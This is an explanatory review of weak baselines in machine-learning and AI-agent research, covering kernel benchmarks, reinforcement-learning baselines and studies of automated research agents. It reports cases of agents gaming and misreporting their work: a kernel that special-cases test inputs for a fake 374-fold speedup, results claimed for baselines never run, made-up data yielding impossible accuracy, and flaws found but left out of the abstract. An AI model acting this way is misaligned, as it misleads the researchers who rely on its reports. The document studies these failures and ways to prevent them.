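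People compare kernels against several kinds of reference. PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, where it carries out each operation separately and writes the result to memory before starting the next. torch.compile analyzes the whole calculation first and merges operations, which reduces memory reads and writes. Chip makers also publish libraries optimized by their own experts, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. PyTorch calls cuBLAS too, so a kernel that does little more than call cuBLAS should be no faster than PyTorch.

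*KernelBench* (2025), a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, measured speedups over both PyTorch's eager mode and torch.compile. With one attempt per task, language models beat eager mode on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. Most of the analysis used eager mode as the reference, because torch.compile adds a fixed overhead that sometimes made it slower than eager mode on small tasks.

The overhead mattered because some tasks were tiny. One, which applied ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later enlarged the task so that it took 6.97 milliseconds. If compiling added 0.01 milliseconds to each run, it would slow the original task by 77% and the enlarged one by only 0.1%. A compiled reference can therefore be slower than an uncompiled one, so a careful comparison would use whichever is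 faster on each task.

In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), agents did much better than the single attempts in KernelBench. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave most models 300 attempts per task on a modified set of tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini sped up the reference code by an average of 1.81 times, and taking the best result from any model on each task raised the average to 2.01 times. METR counted the speedup as 1 when no attempt beat the reference. This makes sense for a user, who would keep the old code, but it means the average can't fall below 1.

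METR describes the starting programs, which served as the reference, as naive PyTorch rather than highly optimized code, and says this makes the tasks much easier. It therefore also ran PyTorch's compiling tools with many combinations of options, some with lower numerical precision, and kept the best result for each task. By METR's account, the original KernelBench results implied a smaller speedup than torch.compile achieves without any language model. METR's agents also could not adapt FlashAttention 2, a kernel written by human experts, to new requirements.

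A result is easier to interpret with more than one reference. Kernels from PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a multi-agent system, were reportedly 2.02 times as fast as those from its earlier version but only 1.56 times as fast as torch.compile at its default settings. KernelAgent beat torch.compile on 65 of 100 tasks. Its kernels also reached 89% of the roofline, a limit set by how fast the chip can calculate and move data, so a perfect kernel could be at most about 1.12 times as fast. A badly configured PyTorch baseline can't inflate the 89% figure, because it isn't measured against PyTorch.

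### One setting, two speedups

Numerical precision can affect a kernel comparison even more than the choice between eager mode and torch.compile. Recent NVIDIA chips contain Tensor Cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication. In a mode called TF32, they round 32-bit numbers slightly before multiplying them, which can be up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can turn TF32 on with one line of code, but the standard KernelBench reference leaves it off. A kernel that uses TF32 can therefore look much faster than PyTorch even if it is no faster than PyTorch with TF32 turned on.

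*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much turning on TF32 in the reference changes the reported speedup. It tested seven language models, not agents, and each model wrote five kernels per task without feedback. On tasks that chain several operations together, kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model, averaged 1.67 times the speed of the standard PyTorch reference. With TF32 turned on in the reference, the same kernels averaged 0.88 times its speed.

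The split of a reported gain from the beginning of this reference works for speedups too, except that the parts multiply. If t_slow is the time of the badly configured reference and t_good the time of the same reference with better settings, then

t_slow / t_new = (t_good / t_new) × (t_slow / t_good)

Here 1.67 ≈ 0.88 × 1.90. The reference alone became 1.9 times as fast, which more than accounts for the reported speedup.

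To compare the references on a single invented task, suppose a matrix multiplication takes 8.5 milliseconds at full precision and 3.8 with TF32. The simpler operations after it take 1.5 milliseconds in eager mode, or 0.7 if torch.compile merges them. A new kernel does the whole task in 6.0 milliseconds.

| Reference | Time (ms) | Speedup of the new kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Eager mode, TF32 off | 10.0 | 1.67 |
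| torch.compile, TF32 off | 9.2 | 1.53 |
| Eager mode, TF32 on | 5.3 | 0.88 |
| torch.compile, TF32 on | 4.5 | 0.75 |

All four speedups are accurate measurements, but only the last compares the kernel with the best PyTorch can do. Zhang and colleagues kept eager mode partly because torch.compile fails on some programs, and they expect torch.compile would have widened the gap on the more complex tasks.

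Zhang and colleagues accepted kernels whose output matched the reference to within about one part in a thousand. That tolerance leaves room for rounding, so the reference should be allowed to round too, as it does with TF32. For someone who needs full 32-bit precision, TF32 would be the wrong reference if the new kernel also calculated at full precision, because TF32 results are less exact.

Language models can write kernels that are faster than PyTorch's in some settings. Zhang and colleagues also ran the tasks in BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 then averaged 1.63 times the speed of PyTorch on the chained operations, and four of the other six models were also faster than PyTorch. Because multiplication is so fast in BF16, memory traffic takes up more of the total time, so merging steps saves more time. However, the average covers only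 correct kernels, and GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of these tasks in BF16, compared with 99% in the main test.

Merging operations also explains one of GPT-5.5's best results, a GELU kernel that ran 8.5 times as fast as eager mode. Zhang and colleagues count this gain as genuine, and TF32 has no effect on it because GELU involves no matrix multiplication. But the reference was slow because it computed GELU as seven separate operations. PyTorch also has a single built-in GELU operation, and torch.compile merges such chains automatically, so the kernel's advantage over either would probably be much smaller.

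Large speedups can also come from kernels that skip the computation. In the ReLU task, every test input was positive, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test input's size and returned the input as is, for a reported speedup of 374 times. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), from Sakana AI, reports fake speedups of 50 to 120 times from similar loopholes and introduces robust-kbench, a stricter set of tests. Stricter correctness tests catch such kernels but don't fix a slow reference, and according to Zhang and colleagues, neither robust-kbench nor KernelBench v0.1 deals with the TF32 setting.

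Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 and added tests with negative, very large and very small inputs, which lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup across all tasks from 1.43 to 0.88. TF32 caused nearly all of the drop on chained operations. On single operations such as ReLU, the new tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 lowered it further to 0.90.

### When the grader can't read the baseline's answers

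The closest parallel in human research comes from reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model answers many questions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The baseline is the same model before training, but it can still be misconfigured. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve reasoning this way and found that most reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when others evaluated the starting model correctly.

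Several settings can lower the score a model gets before training. The prompt may lack the format the model expects, or the program that extracts the final answer may not recognize it. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, may differ from the recommended value. A low length limit can cut off the model's response before it reaches a conclusion. The prompt may also contain no worked examples, which help an untrained model give its answer in the right form.

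These settings can distort the comparison even if researchers use the same ones before and after training. For example, a model might solve 60 of 100 problems but write 12 of the answers in a form the grader can't read, so it scores 48. Training rewards only readable answers, and the model soon learns to write them. If it still solves 60 problems but the grader can now read 59 of the answers, its score rises by 11 points although it is no better at mathematics. Zeng and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of self-improving agents, where adding one sentence about answer format could recover most of a gain.

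Chandak and colleagues suspected that a similar problem explained a surprising result in one of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*. The paper reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer, raised its mathematics score by 21.4 points, while training on correct rewards raised it by 28.8. If the starting score was too low, both gains are too large by the same amount. The difference between them, 7.4 points, doesn't depend on the starting score, so it is a safer estimate of what the correct answers contributed. The paper also reported that random rewards often failed to help other model families.

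Chandak and colleagues compared the seven papers' published numbers but did not rerun the trained models, so a better evaluation might have raised the scores after training as well. They also acknowledge that some of the official starting scores came from prompts with worked examples, while some of the trained models were tested without them. They reasonably argue that training which claims to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. Their analysis shows that the papers hadn't established their gains, although some of the methods may still work.

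### Repairing the starting code

Agents often start from code that people give them, which can contain mistakes. Correcting a mistake raises the score and may be very useful, but it isn't a new method.

Karpathy's research loop provides an example. According to freeCodeCamp, he let it run for about two days on nanochat, his code for training a small language model. The agent ran roughly 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that improved the model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) lists some of the larger ones from Karpathy's account:

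- The attention mechanism, which decides which earlier words the model draws on, lacked a multiplier. As a result, the model spread its attention too widely.
- One group of weights, the value embeddings, had no regularization, the usual safeguard against weights that fit the training data too closely.
- A limit on how far back some layers could look was too strict.
- The optimizer AdamW had poorly chosen values for its betas, which control how much weight it gives to past training steps.

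The first two look like oversights in the code, and the last two look like ordinary tuning. The distinction hardly matters for Karpathy, who wanted a better model, but it would matter if someone presented the final version as a new training method that beats nanochat, because the fair baseline would then be nanochat with the same corrections.

A defect can also make an unrelated idea look good. Suppose an agent working on the original nanochat had invented a new way to sharpen attention. The idea would partly make up for the missing multiplier, and its apparent benefit would shrink once somebody added the multiplier. To find out, the agent needs four runs, with and without the idea and with and without the repair. These invented scores show what it might see:

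| | Without the new idea | With the new idea | Gain from the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 80.0 | 82.0 | +2.0 |
| Repaired code | 82.5 | 82.6 | +0.1 |

If the agent tests only on the original code, it will report a gain of 2 points. An ordinary ablation wouldn't expose the problem, because removing the idea from the unrepaired code does lower the score by 2 points.

Running the starting code unchanged and comparing its result with a published one can catch some defects. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ATTUNE* for an agent at Amazon that speeds up the training of large language models. The agent starts from a recipe, the full set of choices about how to divide the work among GPUs and use their memory. Fan and colleagues first ran four of NVIDIA's benchmark recipes unchanged on the hardware NVIDIA had written them for. Three came within 2% of their published speeds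 and the fourth within 8%.

The agent then made the four recipes 7% to 26% faster. The largest gain, 26.4%, was on the recipe with the 8% discrepancy. Even if that recipe had started 8% too slow, the tuned version would still be about 16% faster than NVIDIA's published figure (1.264 × 0.92 ≈ 1.16). A faulty reproduction therefore can't explain most of the gain.

Gains were larger where the starting recipe came from a different setting. Fan and colleagues adapted a recipe for the model MiniMax-M2 from 128 GPUs to 64 and to their own software, and the agent then made it 2.6 times as fast. Before the agent's changes, the adapted recipe used only 3.2% of the chips' theoretical computing capacity, compared with 28% to 36% for NVIDIA's four recipes. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the models and chips differ, but such a low figure suggests that the recipe suited its new setting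 badly. In one of Amazon's own training jobs, a 3.9-fold gain came partly from turning off an option that moves data out of the GPUs' memory.

Fan and colleagues also warn of settings that alter training without causing an error. One option for mixture-of-experts models drops tokens when an expert is overloaded. Another appears to affect only communication between GPUs, but it also lowers the precision at which gradients are summed. Either could make a baseline slightly worse without any sign of failure in the log.

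Their safeguard is to load the same weights into the old and new versions, give both the same first batch of data, and compare the losses, which measure prediction error. Harmless changes shifted the loss by less than 2%, while serious faults, such as matching each word with the wrong answer, shifted it by more than 150%. The same check would suit a rewritten baseline that can load the original's weights, but it would miss mistakes that only take effect later in training, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

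## How often agents do this, and why

None of the large studies of agent-written research reports how often baselines were weak in both agent and human papers judged in the same way. Several count related faults, and one contains enough figures for a rough estimate.

### What researchers have counted

FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma, ran for more than 417 hours starting in February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied the first 103 papers and reviews of them by PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewer. They used a GPT model to extract the weaknesses listed in each review, checked the results by hand and sorted them into standard categories. Weak baseline comparisons were disproportionately common in papers that scored below 5.0 out of 10, as were missing related work, poor statistical support and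 a lack of sensitivity tests.

This finding doesn't give a rate, because Pal and Mueller plot only the difference between the low-scoring and high-scoring papers. A difference of 20 points could mean 30% versus 10% or 90% versus 70%. The association is also partly circular, because the same reviewer listed the weaknesses and set the score.

The score is a poor guide to quality. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* tested the same reviewer on 200 human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, while the conference's human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02.

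Reviewers ask for more baselines in papers of almost every kind, and Pal and Mueller note that the complaints about FARS closely resemble those about human work. If the reviewer criticised the baselines in 60% of FARS papers, that would be alarming against a human rate of 20% but not against one of 55%. The data for this comparison exist. The researchers who tested the reviewer read all its reviews of the 200 human papers and of 102 FARS papers, but they counted recommendations to accept, not complaints about baselines.

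*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined code, data and logs as well as the finished papers. It covered 800 runs, in which eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted 100 research tasks. An automated judge checked each run for 45 patterns of failure and found 12,712 instances in total.

One of the patterns is missing baselines, and its frequency follows from other percentages in the paper. Missing baselines and four kinds of failed self-review together make up 62% of a larger group, which accounts for 27.6% of all instances:

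0.62 × 0.276 × 12,712 ≈ 2,175

Failed self-review alone accounts for about 1,792 instances, or 14.1% of the total. That leaves about 383 of the 800 runs, or 48%, with missing baselines. Because the published percentages are rounded, the share could be from 44% to 51%.

This is only a rough estimate of how often agents leave out a needed comparison. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues don't report its accuracy for each pattern. The category also seems broader than its name, since it includes a run whose main fault was putting its remaining effort into the wrong part of the problem. Nobody applied the same judge to human research.

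*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* introduced ResearchArena, in which three agents wrote 117 papers across 13 fields of computer science. All three agents tended to compare against older baselines, even when their own related-work sections cited newer methods. There is no count of the affected papers. The agents' instructions had asked for at least one simple baseline and one strong or recent one, with equal compute and tuning, and had forbidden intentionally weak ones.

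The researchers found that experiments departed from the plan in 23.9% of papers. These departures include baselines that the agent planned but never ran, and other omissions such as missing ablations. One agent, Kimi Code, sometimes reported results for baselines it had not run.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state what a good follow-up must include. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions. At least 69 (51%) did not meet the requirements for reproducing the baseline. Lee and colleagues also found misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21 submissions and misreported baseline results in 15. Twelve of those 15 came from the three open-weight models.

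An unmet requirement doesn't necessarily mean the baseline was weak, because the agent may have run it well but left out a required record. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine models tested and scored highest. Grading its own work could have raised its score, but it wouldn't explain why most of the misreported baselines came from open-weight models.

In a still larger experiment, 936 agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks under the direction of 35 human laboratories. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that in continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones), only 11% of 125 agent studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of 166 papers from leading conferences. The paper gives no count of weak baselines.

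The figure for agents may be low because they had fewer good ideas, but also because few of their studies made the kind of claim that a weak baseline inflates. Most diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves. The 76% for human papers doesn't show that their comparisons were sound, since the strongest baseline in a paper may still be weak.

Some baselines are already missing from the research idea, before anyone writes code. ResearchArena's instructions warned its agents that AI-written research ideas often lack baselines, citing work by Si and colleagues. Lee and colleagues cite Si and colleagues for a different result, that the apparent novelty of such ideas largely disappears when someone carries them out. Neither finding shows how often the people who carried out the ideas had to replace the proposed baselines.

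### Rewards for winning

An agent that can stop once its method beats a fixed baseline has no reason to improve that baseline. Rewards seem to affect what agents report. In the 936-agent experiment, negative results eventually earned the same credit as positive ones, and agents reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of all studies.

The AI Scientist can write up a failed idea without presenting it as a success. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop on the limitations of deep learning, which welcomed negative results, and the one that scored above the average acceptance threshold reported a negative result. People had selected the three papers from a larger set, partly because they suited the workshop, so we can't tell from this how often the system reports failures.

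Target scores can't be the whole explanation, however. In the study by Fei and colleagues, 70 of the 100 tasks were open-ended and had no target score. The judge found overclaiming or hidden negative results in 78.1% of the 800 runs, or about 625. Only 240 runs had a target, so even if all of them had this fault, at least 385 of the 560 open-ended runs (69%) did too. By the same calculation, the estimate for missing baselines implies that at least a fifth of the open-ended runs lacked them.

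Giving an agent a target to beat is less risky when people supply the baseline and the agent can't weaken it. In *ResearchGym*, a test that takes its baselines from the code of published research, an agent running GPT-5 beat them in only 1 of 15 evaluations. Newer agents beat such baselines more often, though those tested by Zhong and colleagues often did so by tuning.

### The cost of running rivals

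Running a rival method properly takes time and compute, but some of the clearest failures would have cost almost nothing to fix.

In one run studied by Fei and colleagues, the agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a baseline neural network, an LSTM. The simple model was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The agent reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower.

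The LSTM had barely learned anything. Its R², the share of the variation that a forecast explains, was 0.076, although the agent itself noted that such networks typically exceed 0.6. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the simple model's R² was

1 − (1 − 0.076) × (1 − 0.224)² ≈ 0.44

A typical LSTM would therefore have beaten it. The agent wrote in its review section that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with the win. According to Fei and colleagues, the agent could have retrained the LSTM or added a forecast that repeats the last value, and either would have taken one line of code.

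Other experiments suggest that agents often have the resources they need. Lee and colleagues supplied the original papers' code and data, set no time limit, and restarted each agent up to five times if its work was incomplete, but GPT-5.6 Sol still ran for a median of only 2.9 hours. Kirgis and colleagues' agents finished with much of their budget unused, and the researchers attributed part of the failure to poor judgement about which criticisms to act on.

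In ResearchArena, Kimi Code planned an average of 13.2 experiments per paper but spent only 4.1 hours on the whole project. Claude Code planned 10.6 and spent 13.0 hours. The experiments departed from the plan in 33.3% of Kimi Code's papers and 17.9% of Claude Code's. Moving a third agent, Codex, from one graphics processor to eight faster ones for its more demanding projects didn't raise its average review score, which went from 4.50 to 4.26.

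That score covers the whole paper, so it is weak evidence about baselines in particular. Limits on time and compute may also matter more in other settings. Fei and colleagues limited their agents' time and tokens and acknowledge that this may have contributed to some failures. For baselines that need a large model trained from scratch, the compute required could be the main obstacle for agents, as it often is for people.

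### Reading about a method without running it

Another possible cause is that agents learn about rival methods from abstracts and rarely study the code. None of these studies tests this directly, but some of their results are relevant.

Fei and colleagues found thin literature searches in 54.9% of runs. In 33.9%, the agent found relevant knowledge but didn't use it to design its experiments. ResearchArena's agents similarly cited newer methods but compared against older ones. In those papers, the agent had already found a better comparison, so more searching would not have fixed the problem.

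Agents can fail to reproduce a baseline even when they have the code. All the agents in *Into the Unknown* had the original research code in their workspace, but the five that scored highest on the scientists' requirements still fell short on reproducing the baseline in 38 of 75 submissions. They failed the requirements on literature and originality in only 19. These categories may not be equally demanding, but the gap suggests that stronger agents have less trouble finding out about earlier work than running it properly.

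Agents can also go wrong while writing the code, as those of Trehan and Chopra did when they fell back on training-data defaults.

### Reviewers who see only the text

Automated reviewers often receive the paper without its code or logs. They can notice from the text that a comparison with a competing method is missing, as the AI reviewers of Jr. AI Scientist's papers did, but a badly chosen learning rate or a bug in a reimplemented baseline may not be visible there.

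*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that measured how accurately several faults in agent research, including leaked data and selective reporting, could be detected. Accuracy was 53.7% from the papers alone and 81.5% with records of the work. The audit did not cover weak baselines. In ResearchArena, all three agents' papers scored 0.42 to 0.86 points lower when reviewers could see the code and results, though a different reviewer gave the text-only scores.

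The 936 agents founded their own journal, which produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. An author could therefore get the same criticism for disclosing an untuned baseline as for hiding it, and so has little reason to disclose it.

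While the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a mismatch between the code and the claims in all three. In one, a program that was supposed to check answers had looked up the answer key.

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain how superficial reviewing could sustain weak research. Authors choose between work designed to please reviewers and riskier exploratory work. The advantage of pleasing reviewers is

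D = s + B × [(1 − y) × a + y × b]

where s is the saving in cost, B is the value of getting a paper accepted, and y is the share of reviews that are superficial. The terms a and b are the differences in the chance of acceptance under careful and superficial review.

Suppose that pleasing reviewers saves 1 unit of effort compared with exploratory work, and acceptance is worth 10 units. Careful reviewers accept work meant to please them 20 percentage points less often than exploratory work, and superficial reviewers accept it 10 points more often. The net gain from pleasing reviewers is then D = 3y − 1, where y is the share of reviews that are superficial, so pleasing reviewers is the better strategy once y exceeds one third. If these low-effort papers also add to reviewers' workload, more reviewers will review superficially, which makes such papers even more attractive.

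The model applies to both people and machines. Its numerical examples use invented inputs, so it shows only that such a cycle is possible. Liu and colleagues didn't study baselines, but a paper with several easily beaten baselines may look thorough to a hurried reviewer.

Better detection of flaws wouldn't be enough without a requirement to act on them. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent identified a serious flaw during self-review but still reported its conclusion unchanged. The run with the failed LSTM is one example.

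### Causes that humans share, and causes in the scaffold

Agents and human researchers have several of these causes in common, though they can take different forms.

| Cause | Human researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a win | Publication favours new methods over better baselines | Some scaffolds keep only winning versions or stop at the first win |
| Cost of rival methods | Tuning several baselines can take weeks | Agents often stop with time or money left |
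| More care for the new method | Inventors tune it during months of development | The loop may make dozens of attempts while the baseline stays fixed |
| Review of the text alone | Reviewers seldom rerun the experiments | Automated reviewers often can't see the code |
| Criticism without consequences | A paper can go to another conference unchanged | An agent can record a fatal flaw and submit anyway |

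Automation makes some of these problems worse. An agent can try 50 versions of an idea overnight, which would take a person much longer. Agents can also lose track of their instructions. Kirgis and colleagues found that this happened when the scaffold compacted a long history, replacing earlier work with a shorter summary. A rule about fair baselines given at the start of a long run may therefore have little effect a few days later.

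Fei and colleagues blame the models more than the scaffolds, because similar failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold they tested. Their experiment can't separate the two very well, since six combinations used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. All eight also followed the same six stages, with self-review at the end and no rule that a serious flaw must change the report. Fei and colleagues say a system could refuse a report with a serious flaw until the agent corrects the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

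### Agents that corrected themselves

Some agents correct their results without a person telling them to. In the first laboratory of the 936-agent experiment, 20 of 62 agents publicly made a total of 32 corrections to their own claims before publication. Many did so within hours of announcing a result. Maier doesn't say how many of the corrections concerned baselines.

After the journal's editor warned about mismatches between code and claims, another agent checked its submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the submission in less than two minutes. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. The agent in the personality experiment described earlier also overturned its own main result.

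Agents also sometimes report that their method lost to the baseline. In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol's method beat the baseline when it trained on 80% of the data but lost when it trained on all of it. It also did worse on three new materials. The agent wrote the paper around the full results instead of reporting only the favourable comparison. Lee and colleagues still count the run as a failure because the agent stopped trying to improve the method.

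The strongest models in that test also had the fewest problems with honesty. Lee and colleagues found no misreported baselines and no misleading comparisons in the 45 submissions from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. More capable models may therefore report their comparisons more accurately, but the comparisons can still be poor. Even GPT-6 Astra didn't meet the requirements for reproducing the baseline in 5 of its 15 submissions.

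How people organise the work may matter as much as the model. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the 936 agents' studies with matched human preprints, without seeing who wrote them, and rated the agents' studies about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. Because the Gemini models were given only the text, they may have missed badly run baselines in either group.

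## Setting, rebuilding and auditing baselines

People who run research agents can prevent many weak baselines by preparing the comparison themselves. They can choose the rival methods, check that the code works, and keep the scores where the agent can't change them. If an agent has already made the comparison, someone else can rebuild the baseline or check the agent's records to see where the numbers came from.

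### Fixing the baseline before the run

*ResearchGym*, the test in which an agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in only 1 of 15 runs, was carefully prepared. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences highlighted in 2025, narrowed them to 90 with a language model and filters, and picked five by hand. Each paper compared a new method with older ones. *ResearchGym* removed the new method from the paper's code and kept the older methods, the data and the scoring scripts. The agent received this code and a table of the baselines' scores, with blank spaces for its own results. It had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 for calls to its language model.

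Under this arrangement, the baselines come from the paper, so the agent can't pick an easy one and doesn't have to rewrite them from memory. Every run uses the same prepared software, so an outdated library is less likely to cause problems. The baseline scores also come from the papers, so the agent can't lower them by running a baseline badly. Afterwards, a separate agent searches the logs and the changed files for signs of tampering with the scoring. The researchers had tested this second agent on cheats they planted.

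Because the baseline scores were fixed, failures were obvious. On a continual-learning task, the best of three runs reached 80.4% accuracy, against 86.8% for the strongest baseline. In another run, the agent got a short description of the idea behind the withheld method and reached only 78.5%. An agent that chose its own baseline could have picked an older method that scored lower than its method did.

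The agent's one win depends on which of two versions of the main measure is used, and fixing the baseline doesn't settle which should count. The task was to explain which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction. The agent scored 0.589 against the baseline's 0.448 on one version, but 0.525 against 0.573 on the other. The reported improvement of 11.5% matches the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss.

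It doesn't guarantee a well-tuned baseline either. The baselines in ResearchGym come from papers whose authors wanted their own method to win, so they had the usual reasons to tune that method more. To check their set-up, Garikaparthi and colleagues put each withheld method back and got close to its published score. This shows that the scoring works, but not that the original authors tuned the older methods well. The new methods beat the best baselines by only 1.3 points on the continual-learning task and about 1 point on a task about materials-science texts. Audits of human research have found baseline shortfalls much larger than these leads.

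Reproducing each baseline's published score, as Zhong and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because an exact copy of an untuned baseline is still untuned.

A fixed baseline also goes out of date. ResearchGym's web search excludes anything after October 2024 and blocks 160 addresses related to the papers, so that the agent can't look up the answer. A test needs such limits, but they also prevent the agent from finding newer competing methods. Anyone who wanted to publish a method from one of these runs would have to compare it with those newer methods too.

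Giving the agent baselines may also narrow its ideas. In more than 20 runs on the continual-learning task, every method trained a small set of added weights and penalized changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the baseline code in the workspace often influenced such choices.

### When the agent changes the test

A fixed baseline score is useful only if the agent measures its own method on the same data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, shows what can happen otherwise. The researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test answers in their puzzle about rows of coloured shapes, so the highest accuracy a method could legitimately reach was about 80% or 70%. They then told AI scientist systems that this limit was the best-known score.

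In 4 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy between 97% and 100% after using only part of the data or making up new data. Its papers sometimes left this out. A reader of such a paper would see a new method beating the best-known score by 20 to 30 points. Agent Laboratory, the other system, exceeded the limit once, scoring 71% against a limit of 70% after testing on a subset.

People can prevent this by having the final score computed outside the agent's reach, as Zhong and colleagues did.

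The test data can also influence which version of a method an agent reports. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five experiments, ranked from best to worst by their results on the training data and on validation data (data set aside for choosing between models). The test scores followed the same order at first, and then the researchers reversed them and left everything else unchanged. A selector that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times.

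| Share of 200 trials | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best experiment, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Chose the best experiment, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst experiment, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Chose the worst experiment, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both selectors used the test scores, which can inflate the new method's score even if the baseline's is accurate. ResearchGym allows this to some extent, because the agent can call the scoring script while it works, and it averaged 8.4 attempts per run at the main measure. A safer design holds back a final test set that neither the agent nor its selector sees, and scores the chosen version on it once.

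### Asking a model to build the baseline

When nobody has prepared a good baseline, a language model may be able to build one, as in the experiment by Ellington and colleagues on published deep-learning studies. Its 36 prediction tasks covered eight fields and included predicting how well a compound dissolves, how strongly a drug binds to a protein, and how hard a finger presses, judging by nerve signals.To see how simple baseline strength works, suppose the published method is 90% accurate, a rule that always gives the same answer is 50% accurate, and the automatic baseline is 88% accurate. Then

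strength = (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95

So the simple model achieves 95% of what the deep-learning method gained over the trivial rule.

Claude Opus 5 attempted each of the 36 tasks five times. Each time, it wrote one script and ran it once, for up to 30 minutes, without access to the test answers. Of the 180 attempts, 157 produced predictions that could be scored, and 85 of those used boosted trees. Ellington and colleagues took the median strength for each task. These medians had a mean of 85.7% and a median of 95.5%.

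The mean excludes failed attempts, and counting them as zero lowers it to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. On six tasks the baseline recovered less than half of the published gain, and in all six the model had to work from raw data such as genetic sequences or atomic positions. The model did well on several other tasks with similar inputs, so the type of data doesn't fully explain these weak results. A low strength may mean that the problem needs deep learning, or only that the model wrote a poor baseline.

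A simple model can also have a high strength when its error is much larger than the deep-learning method's. For one task, predicting the energies of carbon-chain molecules, the trivial predictor's error was 11.206 and the deep-learning method's was 0.254. A simple model with an error of 0.80 would have a strength of 0.95, although its error is more than three times the deep-learning method's. For the task on dissolving compounds, the two errors were 1.1024 and 0.95, so a simple model with an error of 1.00 would have a strength of only 0.67, although its error is just 5% larger than the deep-learning method's. Anyone who uses the measure should therefore report the original scores too.

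Ellington and colleagues also varied what the model received on nine tasks, four of them from the main set. They removed the published scores from the papers' text wherever they found them written as decimals or percentages.

| What Claude Opus 5 received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper and all training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract and all training data | 0.83 |
| No text from the paper, all training data | 0.82 |
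| Abstract and half of the training data | 0.80 |
| Abstract and a tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| Abstract and no training data | 0.17 |
| No training data and no test inputs | 0.00 |

With so few tasks, only the drops in the last two rows are statistically significant. Still, the model seems to depend much more on the data than on the paper. An auditor could probably build a useful baseline without reading about the new method, but not if the researchers keep their data private.

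More computing time may help a little. On the same nine tasks, single attempts averaged a strength of 0.88 whether the script could run for 30 minutes or 150. When the model had five hours to keep revising its program, the average rose to 0.96. This difference isn't statistically significant, and the five-hour runs had another advantage, because their task notes usually included the published score.

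The main weakness of the 36-task experiment is that the model often knew what score it had to reach, because the notes it was told to read gave the published score for most tasks. It had little chance to exploit this, since each attempt ran only one script. The 30-minute attempts on the nine tasks also averaged 0.88 when the researchers removed the scores from the notes. But a model that can keep revising until it reaches a known target has the same advantage that research agents often have over a fixed baseline.

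Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with the deep-learning methods' published scores and did not re-run the methods. Some of the methods might do better with more tuning, so a tie shows that the paper hasn't established a need for deep learning, but deep learning might still help. Claude Opus 5 may also have seen some of the papers or data during its training. It scored zero without the training data and test inputs, which suggests that it hadn't memorized the answers, but it may still have remembered which methods work well.

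Every study in the sample had released its data. If researchers who share data also take more care with baselines, simple methods could do even better against the rest of the literature. The opposite is also possible, and the experiment provides no evidence either way.

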